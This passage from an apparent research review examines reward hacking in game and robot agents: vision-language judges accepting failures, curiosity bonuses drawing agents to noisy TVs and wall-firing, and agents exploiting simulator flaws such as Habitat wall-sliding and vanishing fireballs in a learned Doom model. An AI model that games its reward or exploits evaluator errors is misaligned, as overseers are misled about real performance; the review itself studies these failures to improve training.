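Gemini supplied both the training rewards and these results. If Gemini made systematic errors in judging success, the agent could have learned to exploit them, and the curves would have risen in the same way. The team had already written programs that check success in ASKA from the screen, but it reports Gemini's scores for this experiment. Earlier work in Minecraft raised a similar problem. Jiang and colleagues note that the original MineCLIP paper reported 91.6% success at digging a hole and proposed counting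 an attempt as a success if its average MineCLIP reward was high enough. An agent trained to raise that reward would be expected to pass that test. Jiang and Lu instead measured how deep their agent dug.

The second experiment in ASKA provides better evidence. Another Gemini model invented the practice tasks, focusing on the agent's weak skills, such as using the crafting menu. People then gave the agent step-by-step instructions for the early stages of a new game. It got much further than the original SIMA 2 and built a shelter within an hour. The game requires the right materials for a shelter, so the agent couldn't have built one merely by looking successful to Gemini. The result shows that practice on Gemini's scores taught the agent useful skills, although it doesn't show how many of the high-scoring attempts at individual tasks were real successes.

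The SIMA Team repeated the procedure in scenes from Genie 3. The agent trained in city scenes on tasks such as finding a lollipop in a candy store. Its scores on these tasks often rose by 25 points or more, and it also improved on most of the test tasks in natural landscapes. Gemini's scores are the only measure of success in these experiments. But most of the tasks were to reach a visible object, and a model can judge whether the agent has done that more easily than whether a machine works or a wall is complete.

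### What robot studies measured in 2026

Robotics researchers have examined errors like these in more detail, because a simulator or a person can check whether a robot arm completed its task. Their results don't transfer directly to games, where the camera moves with the agent, but the judges are the same kind of model. *FailBench* (2026) tested thirteen judges on 2,197 attempts by robots to handle objects. The best scored 0.77 on balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of successes a judge accepts and the share of failures it rejects. Random guessing scores 0.5. The survey *When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reports that judges did much better when the outcome depended on large movements than when it depended on fine contact, and that none exceeded 0.60 on assembly tasks that depended on fine contact. Cropping the video to the relevant area raised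 the best judge's accuracy by 2.3 percentage points, so part of the problem was that important details were too small.

The errors are often of the more harmful kind, in which the model accepts a failure as a success. Li and colleagues describe one judge that accepted 61 of 101 failed robot runs and another whose errors were all false positives.

In *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026) trained a policy to make a simulated robot arm pick up a nut and put it in place. The reward came from a vision-language model used to detect success from video. The model often signaled success too early, for example when the arm had only picked up the nut. Over five training runs, the reward from the model rose while the true success rate stayed at zero.

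The researchers then gave a second model three expert demonstrations and had it rewrite the judge's instructions. They kept the new wording if the judge made fewer errors on clips from those demonstrations. They counted a false positive as far worse than a missed success. On one task, moving a can, the new instructions changed the judge as follows.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Real successes accepted | 100% | 68.8% |
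| Unfinished attempts accepted | 26.1% | 0% |

Although the new judge missed almost a third of the successes, policies trained on its rewards did better. After about 100 episodes on a real robot that had to put a lid on a pot, the success rate was 20% higher than with the original instructions. Some of the best instructions were wrong, including one that called a blue stick red, apparently because the model perceived it that way.

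The 0% was measured only on clips from successful demonstrations, so the failures among them just showed an expert partway through a task that they later completed. A policy in training also fails in ways that no expert would, and the judge had not been tested on those failures when training began.

Another remedy is to train the judge on robot data. In *VLAW*, Guo, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that a general model was not accurate enough to judge their robot, so they trained it further on real attempts that they had labeled as successes or failures. Li and colleagues report that rewards from RoboReward, another judge trained on robot videos, raised a real robot's success rate at picking up and placing objects from 5% to 50%, compared with 75% when people gave the rewards. Such training doesn't always carry over to new settings. In *FailBench*, judges built to detect robot failures did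 worse than general-purpose models, and extra training sometimes made a model less accurate on data from other sources.

### When success and failure rise together

Rewards from a learned visual model can make a policy more successful while also reinforcing some wrong behavior. *CriticHack* (Li et al., 2026) describes a robot that sometimes carried out the right action on the wrong object, such as opening a different drawer from the one in the instruction. Training on the visual model's rewards increased this failure by 10.9 percentage points and real success by 10.2. Training the same policy on the simulator's own record of success increased the failure by only 1.6 points, which was not statistically significant.

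This could have happened even if the reward model did not give the wrong drawer a higher reward. *CriticHack* explains the effect with a standard result about training that penalizes a policy for drifting from its starting point, as VPT's did. The best policy under such a penalty multiplies the original probability of each outcome by e^(r/β), where r is the outcome's reward and β sets the strength of the penalty, then rescales the results to add up to 1. The table applies this rule to made-up numbers with β = 0.5.

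| Outcome | Reward | Share before training | Share after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opens no drawer | 0.1 | 70% | 38% |
| Opens the right drawer | 0.8 | 20% | 44% |
| Opens the wrong drawer | 0.7 | 10% | 18% |

The wrong drawer scores lower than the right one but much higher than the average attempt, so training makes it more common. Checking the reward model's ranking of outcomes or the policy's success rate wouldn't reveal this problem, because the ranking is correct and the success rate more than doubles. Rising true performance, as in the Playhouse experiments, is therefore good evidence that a reward is useful, but one kind of failure may still be becoming more common.

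A judge can become less reliable as a policy improves, even if it has no influence on training. In *When Better Policies Leave Harder Failures*, Guan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot to place a cube on a tray, using only successes confirmed by the simulator. The average success rate over 20 runs rose from 66.8% to 97.0%. A vision-language model not used in training then judged the attempts. The researchers looked at failures in which the gripper still held the cube above the tray.

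| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Share of these hovering failures that the judge accepted | 31.1% | 50.0% |
| Accepted hovering failures as a share of all attempts | 5.0% | 0.9% |

The judge made fewer mistakes overall because far fewer failures were left, but it accepted a larger share of them. The tray's rim explains much of this increase, because it can hide the gap under a cube that hovers below the top of the rim. In a separate test, the judge accepted 148 of 160 cubes hovering below the top of the rim and none of 160 hovering above it. If those rates also held in the main experiment, the share of hovering failures that were below the rim rose from about a third to just over half.

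The change occurred because training had removed more of the obvious failures than of the hidden ones. It was not reward hacking, because the judge was not used in training and the policy gained no reward from exploiting its errors. Even when a judge is kept out of training, its accuracy on the old policy's failures can overstate how well it will catch the new policy's failures.

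## Rewards for seeing something new

Designers often add a novelty reward when the task reward is too rare to learn from. In *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (2017), Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues tested one in ViZDoom, a research platform based on Doom. Their agent saw grayscale frames of 42 by 42 pixels and had to find a vest in nine rooms. The only task reward was 1 point for the vest. When the agent started 270 steps away, a standard learning algorithm scored 0%, and the same algorithm with a novelty bonus scored 100%. From 350 steps away, the agent with the bonus mastered the task in about two-thirds of training runs, while the agent without it never succeeded.

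Training maximizes the task reward plus a novelty bonus, which is usually weighted. In the most common version, the bonus is a network's error in predicting the next frame.

1. An encoder turns each frame x into a shorter list of numbers, φ(x), called its features.
2. A second network, f, receives the current frame and the agent's action and predicts the features of the next frame.
3. The game produces the real next frame, and the agent receives the squared distance between prediction and reality:

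bₜ = ‖f(xₜ, aₜ) − φ(xₜ₊₁)‖².

4. The training software adjusts f to reduce this error, so the same move earns less next time.

The error tends to be large in places the agent has seldom visited, because f has trained on few examples from them. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) trained agents on this bonus alone. The agents outscored a randomly acting agent in 70% to 75% of 48 2D Atari games, depending on the features. The researchers suggest that novelty and progress often coincide because game designers lay out levels to lead players onward.

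### Why randomness keeps earning the bonus

Suppose the features reduce each frame to one number between 0 and 1. At the end of a corridor, the agent always sees a white wall (1). Elsewhere, it can press a button that turns a screen black (0) or white (1) with equal probability. The network starts by predicting 0.5 in both places, and each visit to the corridor halves its error there. No prediction for the screen is better than 0.5, which is wrong by 0.5 whichever color appears.

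| Visit | Bonus in the corridor | Bonus at the screen |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 2nd | 0.0625 | 0.25 |
| 3rd | 0.0156 | 0.25 |
| 10th | 0.000001 | 0.25 |
| Total over 1,000 visits | 0.33 | 250 |

A correct task reward may not draw the agent away from the screen. With a weight of 0.01 on the bonus and a discount factor of 0.99, pressing the button forever is worth 0.01 × 0.25 / (1 − 0.99) = 0.25. A goal worth 1 point but 300 steps away is worth only about 0.05 at the start. So even an agent that knows the way to the goal gets a higher return by staying at the screen.

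Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues (2021), in *Escaping Stochastic Traps with Aleatoric Mapping Agents*, divide the expected prediction error into variance, bias and noise. Variance comes from having seen too few examples, and more experience reduces it. Bias comes from the limits of the network, and noise comes from randomness in the environment. Only the variance is a good reason to explore, but a bonus based on prediction error depends on all three.

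Ambiguous frames add to the noise even if the game contains no randomness. Suppose two rooms look identical, but opening the door leads to a different view in each. If the agent is in the first room with probability p and the features of the two views are a distance d apart, the best prediction still has an average squared error of

p(1 − p)·d².

With p = 0.5 and d = 1, this is 0.25, the same as for the random screen. Burda and colleagues say more generally that partial observability, a weak network or a poor learning algorithm can trap an agent just as true randomness can.

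### A television in the maze

Burda and colleagues had not seen this effect in their experiments on games, so they built a 3D maze of nine rooms in the Unity game engine to produce it. The agent worked from pixels and could move forward, turn left or right by 15 degrees, or do nothing. It started in the room furthest from the goal and earned 1 point for reaching it. An agent trained only on that reward did not find the goal in any trial, while agents with the prediction-error bonus typically learned to reach it every time.

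The researchers then added a television and an action that switched it to a random channel. The agents learned much more slowly with both kinds of features the researchers tried, though they sometimes learned to reach the goal consistently when training ran long enough.

The problem remains even if the TV has a limited number of channels. Savinov and Lillicrap (2018) explain in *Curiosity and Procrastination in Reinforcement Learning* that even after seeing every show, the agent can't predict which one will come next.

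A similar trap later appeared in the 2D Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, even though no television had been added to the game. In *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) used a standard test setting in which the game sometimes repeats the agent's previous action instead of carrying out the new one. Near the boundary between two rooms, an agent given a bonus for prediction error couldn't predict whether one more step would take it across, so it ended up moving back and forth. It scored 400 points on average, compared with 2,497 for an agent without any bonus.

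### Firing at walls

*Episodic Curiosity through Reachability* (Savinov, Raichuk and colleagues, 2018) tested the same kind of bonus in two 3D environments. In ViZDoom, where the maze never changed and the agent could only move forward and turn, the agent learned to reach the goal in every episode with this bonus.

The second environment was DeepMind Lab, where the researchers generated hundreds of mazes with different layouts and wall textures. The agent saw 84-by-84-pixel color frames and earned 10 points each time it reached the goal within a two-minute episode. One of its nine standard actions fired a laser-like gadget that was useless in these tasks. In the harder mazes, the agent with the prediction-error bonus learned to fire until it ran out of ammunition.

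The bonus for shooting could persist even if the shots' effects were not random. Savinov and Lillicrap write that an agent could in theory predict how a shot changes the view of a wall, but that this apparently takes more knowledge of physics than a standard agent has. The bonus persisted because of the network's limits, which Mavor-Parker and colleagues would count as bias.

Savinov and colleagues measured exploration directly by removing the task reward and scoring each agent by how much of the maze it covered. The agent with the prediction-error bonus scored 72, while an agent that received no reward of any kind scored 191. As Goodhart's law predicts, the bonus agent's coverage rose early in training and then fell, while training continued to optimize for a higher bonus.

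Removing the fire action did not help much. The agent then scored 87, compared with 217 for the agent without rewards. In the videos, the agent that could not fire tended to stay close to walls with varied textures. The researchers suspect this was because a small movement near a wall changes the view more than the same movement in open space.

### Predicting only what the agent can affect

The bonus in these DeepMind Lab experiments already included a safeguard against irrelevant randomness. Pathak and colleagues had designed it with the example of leaves moving in a breeze, whose exact positions are unpredictable and don't matter to the agent. They trained the encoder on a separate task, inferring the agent's action from two consecutive frames. Moving leaves don't help with that task, so training doesn't push the encoder to represent them, and errors in predicting them add nothing to the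 bonus.

The safeguard worked against noise unrelated to the agent's actions. With 40% of each ViZDoom frame replaced by white noise, the agent still achieved a perfect score starting 270 steps from the goal. An agent whose bonus came from predicting raw pixels did much worse than it had without the noise.

Pathak, Gandhi and Gupta (2019) point out in *Self-Supervised Exploration via Disagreement* that an encoder trained to infer the agent's actions fails to filter out unpredictable changes when the agent causes them. A new channel on a television is strong evidence that the agent has just pressed the button, and a flash on the wall is evidence that it has fired, so the encoder has reason to keep these details even though they are hard to predict. It may also drop things that matter, such as a distant door that no single action affects.

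### Predicting a fixed answer

Random network distillation avoids predicting the future. The designers create a network g with random weights and never train it. A second network, ĝ, learns to reproduce its output for each frame the agent sees, and the bonus is the remaining error:

b(x) = ‖ĝ(x) − g(x)‖².

The same frame always has the same correct answer, so if a television has thirty channels, ĝ can learn the answer for each, and the bonus fades even though the channels still appear in random order. In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent with this bonus averaged 8,152 points, compared with 400 for the prediction-error agent. OpenAI's *Reinforcement learning with prediction based rewards* calls the method "immune to the noisy-TV problem."

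That claim is too strong. *URLB* (2021), a benchmark for agents that learn without task rewards, lists random network distillation among the methods that can suffer from the problem. Each white-noise image has a fixed answer, but almost every image is new, so ĝ has to give accurate answers for images it has never seen. If it can't, the agent keeps getting a bonus for looking at static. *Curiosity-Critic* (2026) separates new positions from new images by testing two versions of the method in a 2D grid world. One version receives the agent's position, which stops being new after a few visits. The other receives the image displayed there, which may stay new if it is random.

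The method can also favor odd behavior when there is no television. After the Montezuma's Revenge agent had collected all the points it could reliably get, it often jumped back and forth over a moving skull or stepped on and off disappearing bridges. Its developers suggest that these moments stayed novel because they are hard to reach without dying, and so were rare in the agent's experience.

### Rewarding places far from memory

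Savinov and colleagues proposed a bonus that depends on how many steps separate the current frame from those the agent remembers. The agent stores up to 200 encoded frames and clears this memory after each episode. A network trained on pairs of frames estimates whether the agent could get from one to the other within a few actions. If C is the resulting similarity between the current frame and the memory, from 0 to 1, the bonus in episodes of fixed length is

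b = α(0.5 − C),

where α sets its weight. A frame with C = 0.9 costs the agent 0.4α, and one with C = 0.1 earns it 0.4α. Firing at a wall or changing the channel produces a view only one step away from the last one, so it should earn nothing.

In the coverage test, this agent scored 475, against 72 for the prediction-error bonus. Savinov and colleagues then covered the lower right quarter of the agent's view with a simulated television. In one version, the television showed new static at every step. In another, the agent could use an extra action to switch at random between 30 pictures of animals. The table gives average task scores in mazes where the agent never started in the same room as the goal.

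| Bonus | No television | Static | 30 pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.6 | 8.7 | 6.3 |
| Prediction error | 11.2 | 6.0 | 4.9 |
| Steps from memory | 24.7 | 13.4 | 7.4 |
| Steps from memory, with the network retrained during play | 40.5 | 26.0 | 16.8 |
| True map squares visited | 54.3 | 35.5 | 36.3 |

The last agent received a bonus computed from its real coordinates, which no image could distort, yet it lost about a third of its score. The television therefore lowered the score partly by making the task itself harder, for example by hiding part of the view. In easier mazes, the 30 pictures reduced the score by 69% without a bonus (from 27.0 to 8.5) and by 71% with the prediction-error bonus (from 23.8 to 6.9), so most of that loss can't be due to the bonus. The harder mazes provide better evidence against the prediction-error bonus, because there the agent with it went from doing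 better than the agent without a bonus to doing worse.

The memory bonus remained the best of the image-based methods, but the version with a fixed network scored only 7.4 with 30 pictures, compared with 13.8 with three. More pictures create more combinations of place and picture, which a memory of 200 frames may not cover. The bonus also depends on the network that compares frames. When the researchers used one trained in a single room with unchanging textures, coverage fell to 43, far below that of an agent with no reward. The network may also classify a new room as familiar if it looks just like an old one, and the agent then gets no bonus for finding it.

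### Flowers and water in Pokémon

A novelty reward is much easier to exploit when its memory compares frames by appearance instead of by the number of steps between them. Dharna and colleagues include an account by Peter Whidden, who trained an agent on the 2D game Pokémon Red. His program kept an index of shrunken screen images and gave a reward whenever the current screen had no close match in it. The agent soon learned to leave the starting room, but then stayed in a part of the first town with animated water, flowers and walking characters.

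These animations repeat, but together they can produce many different screens. If the water and flowers have eight combined phases and two characters can each stand on any of 20 tiles, the agent can see 8 × 20 × 20 = 3,200 different images from one spot. Whidden fixed the problem by raising the threshold for how much a screen had to differ from the stored ones to count as new. The agent then explored the rest of the map. With a higher threshold, though, a new place may also count as familiar if it looks enough like an old one.

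Dharna and colleagues point out that the trap depended on the agent's use of raw pixels. If the program had recorded only that flowers were present, the agent would have earned no reward for their movement. They add that this might just shift the problem, with the agent looking for new combinations of whatever the program does record.

### Rewarding improvement

Another approach is to reward the agent only where its predictions can still improve. Pathak, Gandhi and Gupta train five prediction networks and use their disagreement as the bonus. On a random black-and-white screen, all five eventually predict 0.5, midway between black and white, so they agree and the bonus disappears. Mavor-Parker and colleagues train one network to predict both the next frame and the size of its own unavoidable error, then subtract that predicted error from the actual error to get the bonus. On the same screen,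 both are 0.25 (the squared error of predicting 0.5), so the bonus is zero. Both methods need enough samples of the noise to discount it, and until then the agent may still seek it out.

The strongest recent result in a 3D environment comes from Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, who measure improvement directly. Pathak and colleagues had written in 2017 that nobody knew a computationally feasible way to do this. Hou and colleagues train a second network to estimate how large an error the previous version of the prediction network would have made. The bonus is

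b = log(expected old error) − log(current error).

At the random screen, both errors are 0.25, so the bonus is zero. In the corridor, the agent earns a bonus as long as the error keeps shrinking. Because of the logarithm, the agent earns the same bonus for a drop from 0.0004 to 0.0001 as for one from 0.4 to 0.1.

They tested this bonus in MiniWorld, a simple 3D simulator, using a three-room maze with 2,176 positions. The agents saw frames of 160 by 120 pixels and had no task. Their score was the number of positions they visited, averaged over ten runs. In one condition, a wall of the middle room showed random static. In another, when the agent stood idle, a random photograph replaced its whole view.

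| Condition | Positions visited with the improvement bonus |
|---|---|
| No noise | about 1,269 |
| Wall of static | 1,434 |
| Random photograph when idle | 1,340 |

Without noise, a bonus based on distance in time from remembered frames did slightly better, at 1,276, but the improvement bonus came first in both noisy conditions. Averaged over all three conditions, the improvement bonus led the next best method by 95 positions, or 7.6%. The size of that lead is uncertain, because the method's own results varied by more than that between conditions, and it did best with a wall of static. It is clearer that noise did not reduce its coverage, whereas the other methods all covered less with noise, especially when the agent could trigger the noise itself.

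The test measured coverage of one small maze, and improvement in prediction is still a proxy for useful exploration. An agent that slowly gets better at predicting its own laser flashes would earn a bonus for firing, but none in an important area where its predictions have not yet begun to improve.

*Remember to be Curious* (2026) describes a 3D exploration method that builds a 3D reconstruction of the scene from the agent's views and rewards the agent where the reconstruction differs from the camera image. The method assumes that the scene is static, so a flickering television could keep producing differences, and so rewards, even after the agent had explored the room thoroughly.

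### Whether this counts as reward hacking

Dharna and colleagues classify the Pokémon case as reward hacking because the agent satisfied the novelty rule without exploring as its designer intended. One could object that the agent found no loophole and that the bonus was a bad choice. Designers who reward unpredictability should expect an agent to seek out unpredictable things, and Burda and colleagues built their television maze because they expected that behavior.

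The two descriptions are compatible. The score in CoastRunners was also a bad choice, and the definition of reward hacking doesn't require the designers to be surprised. The coverage test in DeepMind Lab fits the definition well because the intended goal was exploration, but the agent collected its bonus by firing at walls and covered less of the maze than an agent with no reward.

The Unity maze is a less clear case. Its designers wanted the agent to reach the goal and added the bonus only to help it get there. In runs where the agent eventually learned to reach the goal, the television delayed learning but did not replace the goal. A novelty bonus also changes as the prediction network learns, whereas Skalse and colleagues' definition compares two fixed reward functions. The bonus can therefore rank the television above the corridor at some points in training but not at others. In the worked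 example, the two start with equal bonuses, and the television's is higher after a single visit.

A better measure of novelty would still leave some conflict with the task. In another DeepMind Lab task, the agent had to collect good objects and avoid bad ones. An agent with a bonus for reaching new squares on the true map scored 8.97, compared with 9.41 for an agent without a bonus. The bonus contained no visual errors, but videos show the agent sometimes running around too much and failing to collect all the good objects.

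## Agents that exploit errors in the simulator

An agent with a correct reward can still fail if it trains in a simulator that differs from the world its designers care about. Roboticists often face this problem because they train in simulation to save time and avoid accidents. It also arises in games when a neural network replaces the game engine.

### Sliding along walls in Habitat

Habitat is a photorealistic 3D simulator for training agents to navigate buildings. In *Sim2Real Predictivity*, Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2019) tested how well results in Habitat predict results on a real robot. Their agents had to reach a point given as a distance and a direction. The agents received images from a forward-facing camera, along with their exact position and heading, and could move 25 centimeters forward, turn 30 degrees or stop. Stopping within 20 centimeters of the goal counted as success.

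The researchers used reinforcement learning to train nine agents for 500 million steps each. They then scanned a laboratory containing cardboard obstacles and ran every agent both in the scanned copy and on a wheeled robot in the real room. All but one succeeded almost every time in the copy. The agents' success rates varied widely on the robot, and the correlation between the two sets of results was only 0.18.

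Much of the mismatch came from how Habitat handled collisions. An agent that walked into a wall at an angle slid along it instead of stopping. Habitat also measured each step as a straight line from start to finish, even if that line passed through the wall. The agents learned to take shortcuts by sliding, and some of their recorded paths were shorter than the shortest possible route. The real robot stops when its bump sensors touch something, so sliding doesn't work on it.

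The table compares the original simulator with a version in which agents stop on contact. Path efficiency gives a successful run more credit the closer its route is to the shortest one.

| | Sliding on | Sliding off |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with the robot, success rate | 0.18 | 0.84 |
| Correlation with the robot, path efficiency | 0.60 | 0.88 |
| Pairs of agents that the simulator ranked in the wrong order | 9 of 36 | 5 of 36 |

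Both columns cover the same nine agents, so better training can't explain the improvement. However, the researchers chose the second setting from 22 combinations of sliding and motor noise because it gave the highest correlation for these agents in this room, so the correlation might be lower for new agents elsewhere.

The robot results in Kadian and colleagues' paper are less dramatic than its claim that sliding policies fail disastrously in the real world. The three agents trained with sliding scored between 0.58 and 0.64 for path efficiency on the robot, while the six trained without it scored between 0.33 and 0.74. The second group had also trained with random errors in its movements, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of sliding. The evidence that sliding inflated the simulated scores is clearer. In a larger set of simulated buildings, turning it off lowered the first group's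 average score by 0.27 points and the second group's by 0.17.

Many game engines let players slide along walls because it makes movement smoother for humans, and DeepMind Lab, the source of the mazes in the novelty experiments, does so by default. Sliding is an error only when the simulator is meant to represent a world where walls stop you. OpenAI's hide-and-seek agents, which did not learn from pixels, exploited a similar flaw in their physics engine to "surf" on top of boxes.

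### A Doom level inside a neural network

Ha and Schmidhuber (2018), in *World Models*, replaced the game engine itself. They used a ViZDoom level in which monsters across a room shoot fireballs and the agent can only move left, move right or stay put. Its reward is the number of time steps it survives, up to 2,100 (about a minute), and the level counts as solved at an average of 750. The agent had three parts:

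1. A compressor reduced each frame, shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels, to a list of 64 numbers.
2. A predictor took these numbers and the agent's action, and gave probabilities for the next 64 numbers and for the agent's death. It carried a memory, called its hidden state, from one step to the next.
3. A controller chose the action from a weighted sum of the 64 numbers and the hidden state. It had only 1,088 weights.

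The compressor and predictor learned from 10,000 episodes of random play. Ha and Schmidhuber then disconnected the game and fed the predictor's output back in as its next input, so that the controller could train entirely on its predictions. They trained the controller with an evolutionary algorithm, testing 64 versions at a time and favoring those that survived longest.

In early experiments, the controller found ways of moving that kept the simulated monsters from firing during some episodes. In others, it made fireballs vanish as they formed. The reward counted survival correctly, but in real Doom an agent can't make a fireball disappear by moving. The predictor was trained only on random play, so it had little basis for predicting the effects of deliberate movement patterns.

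Access to the simulator's hidden state probably made it easier for the controller to find such tricks. In the simulated level, a fireball exists only as a pattern in the numbers that the predictor carries forward. The controller received all 1,024 of these numbers, and 94% of its weights applied to them. It could respond to patterns that came before a fireball, and each of its actions changed the hidden state at the next step. Ha and Schmidhuber compare this to giving a player access to the internal state of the game engine. In the real game, the predictor runs alongside the game and the controller still receives its hidden state, but changing that state does not affect the monsters.

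They did not train a Doom controller without access to the hidden state, so the effect of this access is unknown. Removing it would probably lower the score. In a 2D car-racing game, a controller trained in the real game averaged 632 without the hidden state and 906 with it.

### Making the simulated game less predictable

Ha and Schmidhuber made the simulator's errors harder to exploit by adding randomness. Their predictor represents the next moment as a mixture of alternatives, such as a monster firing or waiting, and the software draws one at random. A temperature setting, τ, controls how often it draws an unlikely alternative. A common rule raises each probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results to sum to 1. If firing has a probability of 10%, it happens in 13% of draws at τ = 1.15, in 1.2% at τ = 0.5, and in about one in 3.5 billion at τ = 0.1.

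The table gives average survival times, with the variation between episodes, for controllers trained at five temperatures.

| Temperature | Score in the learned simulator | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 |
| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1,092 ± 556 |
| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 |
| Random play | – | 210 ± 108 |

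At the two lowest temperatures, the controllers scored almost perfectly in the simulator and slightly worse than random play in the real game. At 0.10, the simulated monsters never fired, whatever the controller did, so it could score well without learning to dodge or to cheat.

A higher temperature helps because it varies the predictor's response to a trick, so the trick no longer works reliably. At 1.15, the simulated level was harder than the real one, and the controller did better in the real game than in training. At 1.30, the simulator was so erratic that the controller learned less, though its results were more consistent.

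A designer who relied only on the simulated scores would have chosen one of the two worst controllers. Ha and Schmidhuber could identify the best temperature only by testing the controllers in the real game.

Randomness doesn't restore information that the compressor lost. The simulated level didn't track the exact number of monsters. The compressor learned to reproduce pixels regardless of their importance, so it preserved the brick patterns on Doom's walls but lost road tiles that mattered in the racing game. Two frames that differ only in a lost detail are compressed to the same 64 numbers, which adds to the perceptual ambiguity already present in the frames.

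### When a simulator reverses the ranking

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* defines this failure in the same way that Skalse and colleagues define reward hacking, but with two worlds instead of two rewards. Write M(π) for the average return of policy π in the simulator and W(π) for its average return in the real environment, under the same reward. The simulator is exploitable if there are policies π and π′ such that

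M(π) < M(π′) and W(π) > W(π′).

In Doom, π might dodge fireballs while π′ makes the simulated ones vanish.

Every case of exploitation yields a case of reward hacking. To construct it, keep the real environment and invent a second reward that pays for each action in proportion to how much more often π′ takes it than π does:

R′(s, a) = F′(s, a) − F(s, a),

where F and F′ are the two policies' visit counts in the real environment. Under R′, the return of π′ exceeds that of π by the sum of the squared differences between their counts, which is always positive. The original reward ranks π higher and R′ ranks π′ higher, so the two rewards are hackable. No designer would choose R′, so this is a link between the two theories more than a description of what went wrong in Doom.

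The reverse doesn't hold. Suppose an agent must either press the left key forever or press the right key forever. A reward of 1 per left press and a reward of 1 per right press rank these policies in opposite orders, so the pair of rewards is hackable. But each return depends only on which keys the agent presses, so errors in simulating the keys' effects can't change it.

A result similar to Skalse and colleagues' main theorem holds for simulators. On the same broad sets of policies, and apart from trivial cases, a simulator either ranks all policies exactly as the real environment does or reverses the order of at least one pair, so in theory exploitability is nearly unavoidable.

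This proof needs a different method from the one for rewards, because a policy's return is linear in the reward but not in the probabilities of what happens next. It compares, at each policy, the adjustment that would raise the return fastest in each world. If the two adjustments point in different directions at some policy, then some small adjustment raises the return in one world and lowers it in the other. If they point the same way at every policy, the two worlds rank all policies identically.

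Even for finite sets of policies, the conditions that guarantee a useful simplified reward don't guarantee a useful simplified simulator, and the paper leaves open which conditions would.

### How far ahead a simulator can be trusted

A reversal may be too small to matter, so the paper also defines a simulator as ε-exploitable if one policy outperforms another by more than ε in the simulator but underperforms it by more than ε in the environment being simulated. Whether a simulator can be ε-exploitable depends on how far ahead the agent looks.

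Suppose an agent earns 1 point per step while alive and nothing once dead. In the real game, stepping left is always safe and stepping right kills the agent 1% of the time. The simulator swaps the two directions, so an agent trained in it learns to step right. Let γ be the discount factor and h = 1/(1 − γ), roughly the number of future steps that count. In the real game, always stepping left has a return of h, and always stepping right has a return of h / (1 + 0.01(h − 1)).

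| Discount factor γ | Horizon h | Real return, stepping left | Real return, stepping right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 10 | 9.2 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 100 | 50.3 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 91.0 |

The same one-point error costs 8% of the return at the shortest horizon and 91% at the longest, which is the one VPT used.

The general result gives a safe horizon. Let δ be the largest error in the simulator's probabilities for what follows any action in any situation (0.01 in the example). With rewards between 0 and 1, no reversal larger than ε is possible in both worlds as long as h is at most

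H = [1 + ε + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)] / 2.

For ε = 1 and δ = 0.01, H is 11. The example reaches this limit exactly, because at h = 11 the mistaken policy earns 10 instead of 11.

This guarantee isn't practical for a learned simulator of a 3D game. Since δ is the largest error anywhere, a single situation where the simulator is completely wrong makes δ equal to 1 and reduces the safe horizon to 1 + ε. The bound can also be far too pessimistic. For two pairs of worlds found by computer search, it allowed reversals of about 8.8 and 8.5 points, while the largest reversals among the policies compared were 0.66 and 4.35. The theory also assumes a finite number of fully visible states. It still explains why small prediction errors can matter so much in long tasks and why a low average error is not enough.

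Designers can keep simulated episodes short so that errors have less time to accumulate. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) describes MBPO, a method that starts each simulated episode from a recorded real state and runs it for only a few steps.

### Dreamer 4 in Minecraft

Minecraft needs much longer horizons, since experienced human players take about 20 minutes, or 24,000 actions, to find a diamond. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025), by Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, presents Dreamer 4, an agent that found diamonds in the real game without playing it during training. It learned in three stages, entirely from 2,541 hours of recorded human play.

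1. A world model with 2 billion parameters learned to predict what the screen would show next, given the player's keyboard and mouse actions.
2. The researchers added a policy that imitated the players and a reward model that predicted when they completed any of 20 tasks, such as mining a log or crafting a furnace.
3. The policy practiced by reinforcement learning inside the world model. Each episode began with a recorded scene, the world model generated what followed from the policy's actions, and the reward model scored the result.

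Both the world and the reward are therefore learned, so an agent could exploit errors in either. But the researchers tested the policy in the real game, a check missing when SIMA 2 practiced in Genie 3. They ran 1,000 hour-long episodes, each in a new random world with an empty inventory, and prompted the agent with one task after another. The table compares the policy before and after it practiced in the world model.

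| Item obtained | Imitation only | After practice in the world model |
|---|---|---|
| Wooden pickaxe | 97.3% | 96.6% |
| Stone pickaxe | 89.4% | 90.1% |
| Furnace | 51.1% | 58.1% |
| Iron ingot | 27.8% | 39.5% |
| Iron pickaxe | 16.9% | 29.0% |
| Diamond | 0.0% | 0.7% |

Practice made little difference on the easy items but greatly improved results on the hard ones. The agent also became faster. When it succeeded in getting the iron pickaxe, it took 13.3 minutes on average, down from 17.0 before practice. If it had mostly learned tricks that work only in the simulator, these results should have stayed the same or got worse. The diamond result is less certain because it comes from seven episodes.

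Practice in the real game has produced better results. After about 194,000 hours of play during reinforcement learning, VPT's agent obtained an iron pickaxe in more than 80% of ten-minute episodes. Dreamer 4 is more relevant to tasks where that much practice would be too slow or dangerous.

### What keeps Dreamer 4 close to the real game

Making the simulator more accurate is part of the solution. In tests of Dreamer 4, a person attempted 16 tasks inside several Minecraft world models, such as building a wall or riding a boat. The player completed 14 in Dreamer 4's model, five in the larger version of Oasis, and none in Lucid. After the player placed a few blocks in Oasis, large structures appeared that the player had not built. An agent rewarded for finished walls could learn to place a few blocks and wait for the model to generate the rest.

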